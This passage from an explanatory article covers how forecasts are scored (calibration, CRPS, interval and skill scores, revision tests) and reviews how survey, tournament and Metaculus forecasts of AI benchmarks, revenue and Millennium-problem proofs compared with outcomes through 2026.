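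Dimitriadis and colleagues also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve could deviate from it by chance. Without such a band, readers can easily read too much into a calibration curve. Levermore (2023) drew a calibration curve for 32 AI tasks from a 2016 survey of researchers, but it had only seven forecasts at the 50% point and one at the 90% point. With a single forecast, the observed frequency can only be 0% or 100%, so the 90% point is almost no evidence of how well calibrated the researchers were.

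### Scoring a forecast of a date

A forecaster might give an event a 10% chance by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2028 and 90% by the end of 2034. To score this, an evaluator joins the three points into a curve that gives a probability for every date between them. The simplest method uses straight lines. The chance then rises by 40 percentage points over the six years after 2028, or about 6.7 points a year, so the forecast implies roughly 57% by the end of 2029. A smooth curve would give a slightly different figure. If the difference matters, the forecaster should choose the method.

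Scoring forecasts without interpolating between their stated points can distort the record. In the 2016 survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI could write good Python code within three years and 50% within ten. Levermore checked the forecasts at five and a half years and rounded down to the nearest stated probability, which was 10% for this one. A straight line between the two points gives about 24%. He judged that AI had succeeded, so rounding raised the Brier score from 0.57 to 0.81. He acknowledged the problem and said that fitting a full distribution would be better.

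Reading off a single year uses only part of the forecast. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses all of it by taking a Brier score at every moment and adding them up over time. If F(s) is the stated chance that the event happens by time s, and H(s) is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, then

> CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − H(s))² ds

A yearly version shows how it works. Suppose the event happens during 2030:

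| By the end of | Stated chance | Had it happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | no | 0.010 |
| 2027 | 30% | no | 0.090 |
| 2028 | 50% | no | 0.250 |
| 2029 | 57% | no | 0.321 |
| 2030 | 63% | yes | 0.134 |
| 2031 | 70% | yes | 0.090 |
| 2032 | 77% | yes | 0.054 |
| 2033 | 83% | yes | 0.028 |
| 2034 | 90% | yes | 0.010 |

The total is about 0.99, measured in years. Someone certain of 2028 would score 2, because they would have been completely wrong at the end of both 2028 and 2029. For a forecast of one exact date, the CRPS is the size of the error, so readers can use it to compare a single date with a full distribution. Metaculus rescales each question's range to 0 to 1, which turns the CRPS into an average of Brier scores over all possible cut-offs.

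Many of the events in current technology forecasts haven't happened yet, so nobody knows their dates, but leaving them out would bias the record towards early events. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, deal with the same problem at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where a flood forecast covers seven days and the river may not flood in that time. They add up the squared errors only as far as a fixed cut-off. If the event in the table hadn't happened by the end of 2029, the score at that point would be the sum of the first four rows, about 0.67. A forecast of "never" would score 0 so far. This is a fair way to score the years to 2029, but forecasts of 2031 and 2100 would get the same score.

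The logarithmic score can also be adapted for events that are still pending. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) set the penalty at −ln(1 − F), where F is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by now. If F is 57%, the penalty is 0.84. A seemingly reasonable adjustment can easily stop a score from rewarding honest forecasts. Jonkers and colleagues report that other researchers found this problem in an earlier adaptation of the CRPS, which is not always proper. Jonkers and colleagues use a cut-off that never depends on the forecast, and an organiser can do the same by fixing the scoring date before anyone answers.

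Taggart and colleagues show that an improper scoring rule can rank the wrong forecaster first. They simulated five forecasters predicting when 10,000 products would fail. The forecaster who had the best information and used it correctly came first under both the CRPS and the logarithmic score. A third, improper rule gave credit in proportion to the probability density at the actual failure time. Under that rule, the top forecaster was one who had the same information but made predictions that were too early and too narrow.

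They also prove that there is no sound way to score a forecast of the average date while some events are still pending. If a forecaster moves a 10% chance from 2036 to 2136, the average shifts by ten years, but the probability of anything observable before 2036 stays the same. A median or a range doesn't have this problem. Forecasters who want their forecasts checked before the event should give a median, and preferably some percentiles as well.

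### Scoring a range

The same forecast includes a range of 2026 to 2034, with an 80% chance that the true year falls within it. A forecaster who gives twenty such ranges should expect about sixteen to contain the true value. If only nine do, the ranges were too narrow.

Counting hits is a good check on calibration but a poor measure of usefulness. A forecaster could reach exactly 80% by giving four very wide ranges for every very narrow one. The interval score, where lower is better, discourages this by adding the width of each range to a penalty for missing. A wider range adds more to the score but is less likely to incur the penalty. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance between the range and the truth. The range from 2026 to 2034 scores 8 if it contains the date, and 8 + 10 × 2 = 28 if the event happens in 2036.

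Counting only the early results distorts the record for date ranges, as it does for yes-or-no questions. At the end of 2029, a range of 2026 to 2034 could already have proved correct, but no one can show that it ended too early until 2034 has passed.

### Skill against a baseline

A Brier score of 0.08 is impressive for coin-toss questions and poor for events that happen once in twenty times. The usual correction compares the forecaster with a baseline:

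> skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A baseline that always forecasts the overall frequency, m, scores m(1 − m), which is the uncertainty term. Against this baseline, A's skill is 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 36%, C's is 27% and B's is zero. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, in which calibration error is subtracted from discrimination and the result is divided by uncertainty.

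This explains why many lists of "no earlier than" claims have good records. Suppose a sceptic names twenty products and says that none will arrive before 2030, and one does. The sceptic was right about nineteen of the twenty, and if each claim counts as a 0% forecast, the Brier score is an excellent 0.05. But someone who knew only that about one such product in twenty arrives in that time, and forecast 5% for each, would score 0.0475, which is slightly better. Relative to that forecast, the sceptic's skill is −5%. If six products had arrived, the same list would have a skill of −43% relative to a forecast of 30% for each.

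The sceptic may still know a great deal, but a list with the same forecast for every product is no evidence of it. A better test would include some products the sceptic expects to arrive, or have the sceptic give each product its own probability. An enthusiast who says "by 2030" about twenty things has the same problem in a period when almost everything arrives.

The right baseline depends on what a forecaster could have known at the time. How often the events happened is known only afterwards, so it can be a harsh baseline, and MacKay warns that calculating a baseline from the same outcomes can make the skill score improper. For technology, a fairer baseline is often "no change" or "the trend continues", recorded on the day of the forecast. Even then, he argues, there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments whose events happened at different rates.

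Baselines also differ between kinds of question. On yes-or-no questions, always saying 50% scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average. On 88 numerical AI questions, Metaculus found that spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range gave a CRPS of 0.172. A raw score of 0.17 would therefore be clearly better than the baseline on yes-or-no questions but about equal to it on the numerical ones.

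### The Brier Index

Brier scores are hard to explain to people who don't use them, partly because nobody thinks in squared probabilities. Kučinskas and colleagues propose a more readable version:

> Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A forecaster with perfect foresight gets an index of 100%, one who always says 50% gets 50%, and one who is certain and wrong every time gets 0%. A's index is 60%, C's is 57% and B's is 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute has made the index the main measure on ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasting ability.

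A's index of 60% is what someone would get by saying 60% for every event that happened and 40% for every event that didn't. A was on the right side of 50% eight times out of ten, so the index is not the percentage of correct answers, though it is easy to mistake for one. Someone who said 51% for every event that happened and 49% for every event that didn't would always be on the right side of 50% but have an index of only 51%.

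The index ranks forecasters exactly as the Brier score does, because one always rises when the other falls. Unlike the Brier score, though, it is not strictly proper. Kučinskas and colleagues conclude that it is, but a reader corrected this in the comments. On a single question, the index is 100% minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which rewards exaggeration. MacKay notes that a non-linear function of a proper score usually isn't proper. Over hundreds of questions the incentive to exaggerate almost disappears, so this hardly matters for a large leaderboard. An organiser with few questions should reward forecasters on the Brier score and publish the index for readers.

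Changing the scale can also change a forecast. Kučinskas and colleagues had fitted a straight line to the best language models' Brier scores and estimated that the models would match superforecasters in March 2027. Fitting a straight line to the index instead gave May 2027, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. The two-month difference is small compared with the margins of error, which span about two years.

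### Luck, sample size and shared causes

One different outcome would have reversed the ranking of A and C. A put 80% and C put 95% on an event that didn't happen. If it had happened, A would have scored 0.10 and C 0.0925, putting C ahead despite its overconfidence.

MacKay works out how long such luck can last by comparing two forecasters on events that each have a true probability of 50%. One knows this probability, and the other is always 10 points off. The error worsens the second forecaster's score by 0.01 per question on average, but chance moves that score by about 0.1 either way on a single question. The effect of chance on an average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so it takes 100 questions to bring it down to 0.01. The worse forecaster still wins about 16% of the time after 100 questions and 2% of the time after 400. The same reasoning gives about 38% after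 ten questions.

He suggests treating a score gap of less than 0.02 over 100 questions as possible luck when two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 10 points. He won York's 2010 tournament, which covered 64 matches, by 0.002 over a runner-up who had copied the bookmakers' odds, and he concludes that he was probably lucky.

There are often few AI questions to score. When Metaculus examined its record, it had 64 settled yes-or-no questions about AI, and its users' combined forecast scored 0.207 on them. In a simulation, a perfectly calibrated forecaster giving the same probabilities scored worse nearly a quarter of the time. The score is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, but also with a fair amount of miscalibration.

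That simulation assumed that questions settle independently, which is doubtful for AI. If progress speeds up, systems will pass many tests early. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to each of fifty milestones. She thinks there is a 25% chance of fast progress, in which case three-quarters of them will happen, and a 75% chance of slow progress, in which case 15% will. On those assumptions, 30% is the right forecast for each milestone: 0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 15% = 30%. Yet the share that happens will almost certainly be near 75% or near 15%, so her calibration curve will look very poor either way.

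Statisticians describe this by an effective number of questions, N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r), where N is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between their outcomes. In this example r is about 0.32, so the fifty milestones give as much information about her calibration as roughly three independent ones would. Correlation also makes the chance bands on a calibration curve too narrow if they assume independent cases, as Dimitriadis and colleagues note theirs do. A fifty-first benchmark would add little information, while questions from other fields, or from periods when progress ran at a different speed, would add much more.

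### What revisions can show before the outcome

When forecasters answer the same question repeatedly, their revisions give some evidence of how well they forecast before the outcome is known. A rational forecaster's probability today should equal the probability she expects to give, on average, at a later date. If she expects to be at 60% next month on average, she should say 60% now. Her revisions should therefore average zero, and nothing she already knows should predict a different average.

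A forecast can still be more likely to fall than to rise. A comment on *is metaculus slow to update* gives the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day for ten days, hoping for a zero. The chance of at least one zero starts at about 65%. It drops to 61% after one day without a zero and 57% after two, and it keeps falling until a zero appears or the rolls run out. On the first day, the forecast has a 90% chance of falling to 61% and a 10% chance of jumping to 100%, which averages 65%. Most questions of the form "will it happen by 2029?" behave like this, so a long, steady decline doesn't show that a forecaster is bad.

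A simple form of the test plots each revision against the probability before it. A rational forecaster would produce a flat line. An upward slope means that high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, a sign of entrenchment, while a downward slope suggests overreaction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses this form of the test on AI agents.

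Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure how much a forecaster moves. They add up the squares of all the revisions and compare the total with the fall in p(1 − p), the forecaster's uncertainty. For a rational forecaster the two are equal on average. For one revision from p to p′, the difference between them simplifies to

> (p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

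and the right-hand side averages zero because the expected value of p′ is p. Two coin tosses show it at work. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, where the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the forecast goes to 50% and then to 100% or 0%, and the squared movements add up to 5/16. If the first toss is tails, it goes straight to 0%, for a total of 1/16. The average is 3/16.

In a tournament with more than three thousand forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical questions, Augenblick and Rabin found that forecasts moved 20% more than the forecasters' gains in certainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on a large sports betting market came close to the rational standard once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. *is metaculus slow to update* looked for momentum in about 1,000 Metaculus questions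 and found that a rise one day was usually followed by a slight fall the next. The likely cause was noise on questions with few forecasters. The busiest questions may have had a little momentum, but the evidence was weak.

The way people revise their forecasts can also indicate their skill. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts, while the least skilled tended to reaffirm their first answer or make rare, large changes. An organiser could use this pattern to guess who is skilled years before a 2029 question resolves, although it is a group tendency and only weak evidence about any one person.

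A single forecaster's revisions on one question rarely prove anything. If the forecaster starts at 50%, total movement must exceed 5 for the simplest version of Augenblick and Rabin's test to reject rationality with 95% confidence. That is equivalent to swinging between 25% and 75% more than twenty times. A forecaster who moves very little on one question can never fail the test. Passing doesn't show accuracy, because someone who picks 90% for no good reason and never changes it has no predictable revisions until the answer arrives.

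Forecasters can fail the test because they update irrationally, or because they update correctly from a mistaken idea of which evidence they were likely to see. In *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, Molavi (2021) describes people who start at 50% and always become more confident, moving to 80% a quarter of the time and to 100% otherwise. Their average revision is upwards, but either explanation could account for it. Molavi proves that, if an observer knows nothing about a person's model of the world, almost any pattern of revisions could be rational. The distinction matters less to someone relying on the forecast than to a psychologist, because a panel that keeps revising in one direction across many separate questions had a model that was wrong in that direction, whatever the cause.

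Revised dates need more cautious interpretation than revised probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that no similar limit applies to changes in an expected value, such as an average date, unless the forecaster also states how uncertain that value is. A median date that keeps moving later is not necessarily a mistake either. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each year that it hasn't happened yet, the median is always about six and a half years away, so a forecaster who knew this would have to move the date one year later every year until the event happened.

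## How forecasts of AI test results and tasks have scored

In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when machines would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, beating the best StarCraft players and writing a good high-school essay. One version of the survey asked how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore scored the median answers to that version in early 2023. The survey defined a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, so he subtracted a year from the time since the survey and checked what the researchers had expected to be feasible within five and a half years.

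He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% range of 7 to 15 because some cases were debatable. The researchers judged the overall pace well. Their answers implied that AI would have met about 9, and their Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better. It would have been 0.27 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if they had put every milestone closer by the same factor.

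It is less clear whether the researchers knew which tasks would come first. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random once and got a worse score, 0.31, which suggests that they did. But his figures give an average of about 0.27 over all possible shuffles, so the researchers' sense of the order improved their score by only about half as much as his single shuffle suggested. Someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that AI went on to meet, would have scored 0.21, the same as the researchers. This is a harsh baseline because nobody knew that share in 2016, but it suggests that little of the researchers' score came from telling easy tasks from hard ones.

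Levermore's rounding down worsened the researchers' score on the milestones that AI met, such as writing Python code, but improved it on the 22 that AI hadn't met. The researchers gave AI a 50% chance of beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds within four years, and a 90% chance within six. A straight line gives 80% at five and a half years. AI hadn't beaten them by then, so the squared error should have been 0.64, but rounding to 50% cut it to 0.25. Using straight lines for all 32 milestones gives an overall score of 0.22, close to Levermore's, so the two effects almost cancel out.

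AI advanced faster than expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. By early 2023 it could give good answers to open-ended factual questions, which the researchers had expected around 2026. It still could not fold laundry as well as people or beat the best StarCraft players, both of which they had expected by about 2021.

Some of the grades are debatable. Levermore marked the high-school essay as not yet done, while Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, recorded it as done in 2023, the year the median researcher had predicted. With only 32 milestones, a few such decisions could noticeably change the score.

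### The same questions six years later

AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022, and the new answers make the old ones look lucky. The list still contained all the 2016 tasks, including some that AI had already done. These are some of the median dates that Alexander sets beside his own judgement of when AI first did each task:

| Task | AI first did it | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
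| Play poker at World Series level | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Write simple Python code | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

The researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to reach the poker milestone in five years, although a system called Pluribus had beaten professionals three years earlier. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do. ChatGPT is a useful test of this explanation because OpenAI released it three months after the survey closed. By Alexander's grading, it met five more of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

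Alexander also counts nine milestones that came earlier than the dates forecast in 2022 and none that came later. But he was writing in 2023, and the earliest of those dates was 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet.

The drift in the dates is better evidence. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. Grace and colleagues report a similar drift for 18 tasks that they compared with 2016, with later dates for 15 and earlier dates for three. Alexander suspects that people answer "about six years" for any task that seems hard but possible, whenever they are asked. If the task then arrives in 2023, the 2016 forecasts look much better than the 2022 forecasts, though both groups reasoned in the same way.

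In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, conducted after ChatGPT's release, the average date researchers gave for the 32 tasks repeated from the 2022 survey was one year earlier than before. They gave several tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028, including fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further for a new purpose) and building a payment-processing website from scratch.

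AI has probably met the fine-tuning milestone already. RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems from METR, includes fine-tuning GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. According to Epoch AI, the best AI score at the end of 2025 was 1.13 on a scale where human experts score 1, though that covers only five of the seven problems. It is harder to tell from test results whether AI has met the payment website milestone. At the end of 2025, AI systems could repair about four in five of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, but building a whole site is a different task, and a judge would want to see a system do it.

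### Too low on AI, too high on climate technology

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) produced a more one-sided error. Its participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts by the Forecasting Research Institute's count, stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled. The institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

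| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are related, because better language models raise scores on all these tests together. The table is therefore closer to one large misjudgement about the speed of AI than to four separate ones. If the results were unrelated, the chance of all four would be about 3 in 100,000 based on the superforecasters' forecasts, and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'.

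The participants were too optimistic about two climate technologies, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They did worse on machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air, which the superforecasters expected to remove 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

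The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. This may help to explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, a gap that chance could easily produce. A planner who read only the overall scores would miss that the choice of group mattered a good deal on AI benchmarks.

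Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of existential risk, so the short-range results give little reason to trust one group's long-range risk estimates over another's.

### A survey that came close

Forecasters did much better in a survey that covered only 2025. As Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe, 421 people answered it between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year:

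| Benchmark | Start of survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were well short and one was too high. Half of the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were not a typical group. The timing also helped them somewhat, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. More than half of the year's rise on that benchmark therefore came before the last people answered.

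The same respondents were less accurate about revenue and public opinion than about AI test results. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (a recent month's revenue multiplied up to a full year) was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. The organisers had given them an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, their expected growth rates would have given a forecast of at most about $19 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

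Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give real help to people without expert training.

### Forecasts beaten before their deadline

The forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) cover later dates, and AI progress has already exceeded several of them. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts with results up to October 2026. Todd writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025.

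On FrontierMath, Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Corrections to the benchmark in June 2026 may explain some of that rise, because a faulty answer key can mark a right answer as wrong, but they could hardly explain most of it.

Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro are harder to judge because the published results disagree. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard problems, which already matched the median expert's forecast for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the median forecast for 2026 as only 14%. Todd, however, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

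The discrepancy is probably due to the test's small size. The hard set for the third quarter of 2025 had 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five (33%). Todd's figure of 53% corresponds to solving eight out of 15, so it probably comes from another model or another quarter's problems. The gap of 20 percentage points amounts to three problems.

Either figure is far above 14%, which is about two problems out of 15. A commenter on the institute's article gave a reason not to make too much of this. When the panel answered, four models had each solved one hard problem, and between them they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 then solved two more. The best single score therefore rose fivefold, while the number of problems that at least one AI could solve rose from three to five.

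Forecasts of METR's time horizon were also too low. Most panellists expected the 80% time horizon, the length of task AI completes 80% of the time, to reach three hours by the end of 2026. Todd reports that AI passed that mark in April. In October, he still thought his own forecast of six hours, with a range of about five to nine, was reasonable.

The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. Their combined figure had already reached $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress, put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion. These figures are some evidence against the idea that people underestimate AI only in tests and overestimate it in practical use, because customers pay for products they can use.

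No one can give LEAP an overall score yet, and the early results are lopsided because only forecasts that are too low can fail before their deadlines. Todd's median for revenue at leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. He thinks it may prove too high, but an October comparison could not show that. His two clear misses among five panel forecasts were both much too slow.

In a survey in April and May 2026, both experts and superforecasters on the panel expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

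### Metaculus on a wider mix of questions

Most of these forecasts concern rising test scores. The AI questions on Metaculus also cover company strategy, funding, laws and academic publishing, so they test a broader kind of judgement. Metaculus's own latest analysis, from 2023, covers 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. It compares the "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, with the platform's adjusted, extremised forecast:

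| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Adjusted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

On yes-or-no questions, the community forecast improved on the baseline by 17% and the adjusted forecast by 27%. On numerical questions, the community forecast improved on it by 44% and the adjusted forecast by 40%. The adjustment didn't help on numerical questions, partly because users had been overconfident on the questions they got most wrong, and moving their forecasts further made their overconfidence worse.

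Metaculus published the analysis to answer a claim that its AI forecasts were close to chance. The claim relied on a Brier score of 0.237 from a smaller selection of questions. Metaculus was right to object, but 0.207 isn't impressive either, and an uninformed baseline is easy to beat. Alexander cites the forecaster Vasco Grilo's comparison of Metaculus with a formula based only on how often similar events happened before. Metaculus's advantage was 0.88 on AI questions and 1.25 on all questions. The advantage may be smaller on AI questions because AI is harder to forecast, or because Metaculus asks harder questions about it.

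An average score also doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. An analysis published by the research funder Open Philanthropy found errors in both directions in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power, measures of academic publishing and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The tournament offered prize money, which evidently didn't remove the benchmark error. Unlike the tournament's economic forecasts, later forecasts of revenue were too low.

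All this predates the rapid gains of 2025 and 2026. A new analysis with the same method would probably show larger errors in benchmark forecasts, and might show that Metaculus users adapted faster than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys.

### Were the company leaders right?

In his comparison, Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most over the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. In his view, a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

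This ranking is less well supported than the XPT results. Todd chose which statements and questions to compare, and he didn't apply a scoring rule to them. Many of the leaders' predictions have no probability or clear threshold, and someone who picked different quotations could reach a different conclusion. Todd had also argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so a finding that AI beat expectations suits his case. To his credit, he reports that his own numbers were too low and that he called some of his panel forecasts "rushed".

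His rule for reading company leaders is also generous. Something promised in six months that takes 18 has taken three times as long. That delay may matter little for a test score, which rises soon anyway, but it would matter to a customer who has planned a product launch around the date.

He has a stronger explanation for why his early forecasts were low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, even though AI stayed on the faster trend. But he also misread benchmark curves, which was an error. He hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected for both, and he says his later forecasts were more accurate.

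### Unsolved mathematics

The largest miss concerns unsolved mathematics problems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous ones, the Millennium Prize Problems. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem of this kind within 27 years, or by about 2050, VentureBeat reports. Little more than a year later, in the December 2024 survey, the median had slipped by four years to about 2054, according to Todd.

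Other forecasters gave nearer dates, but for different events. LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one. The experts gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 60% by 2040. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to operate independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". He credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress. Gary Marcus had dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

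On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a solution produced by one of the company's internal systems. The problem is whether a smooth fluid flow, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations, can break down. According to the proof, it can develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop giving sensible values, within a finite time. OpenAI released the proof as a written paper and in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

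People immediately began to dispute who deserved credit for the result. According to Fortune (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used models from both companies to find a strikingly similar solution to one part of the problem, though they had no proof of the whole. The dispute hardly matters to a forecaster, since AI did much of the work on either account.

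Scientific American raises the more important objection that OpenAI's method depends on forcing, an outside force added to drive the fluid. The official wording allows this, but many experts think of the problem without it, and some may feel that OpenAI solved it through a loophole. A forecasting question tied to the Clay Institute's text would resolve as "yes", but a question on whether "mathematicians agree that AI has solved the problem" would have to stay open for now.

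A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Lean can confirm that each step follows from the last, but people still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one the paper claims to prove.

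The fate of that one proof became less important to the forecasts in November. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that on 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, and Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. He developed the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and it is about 17 million lines of Lean.

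A day later, in an unusually fast check, two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. They ran the proof through several independent checking programs to guard against a fault in any one of them, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

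No human yet fully understands the proof, including, he admits, Alpöge himself. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award him the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the prize rules come from "a pre-AI era", as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported on 2 December. The rules require an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so an award before December 2028 is very unlikely, even if the proof is sound.

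How each question resolves now depends on its wording. AI clearly gave substantial help with the Riemann hypothesis, so LEAP's question should resolve as "yes", well before most experts forecast. The Metaculus question remains open, because Alpöge steered the work on Riemann, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would still need to appear in a journal. Even if every current proof failed, AI has come far closer to solving such a problem by 2026 than the researchers' median date of 2054 would suggest.

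Forecasters continued to be surprised after the September announcement. Understanding AI reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

One forecast, about another Millennium problem, is still open. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved half of the problem, which concerns the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics, and a committee of five physicists that it had convened accepted the proof in November. The other half, the "mass gap", remains unsolved. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, guesses in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that a solution is "pretty far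 off". He gave no date or probability, so it will be hard to say how soon a solution would have to come to prove him wrong.

### What the errors have in common

Forecasters most underestimated AI in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Automatic checking can't fully explain this, because a computer can also keep score in Angry Birds, where AI succeeded later than forecast. Perhaps few laboratories cared enough about the game to try hard. The surveys told researchers to ignore whether anyone would choose to build a system, but the record doesn't show whether a milestone was missed because nobody pursued it or because it was too difficult.

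Forecasters also tended to assume that the harder a task is for people, the harder it is for AI. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to take 50 years to prove publishable mathematical theorems and five and a half years to fold laundry, but it proved such theorems first.

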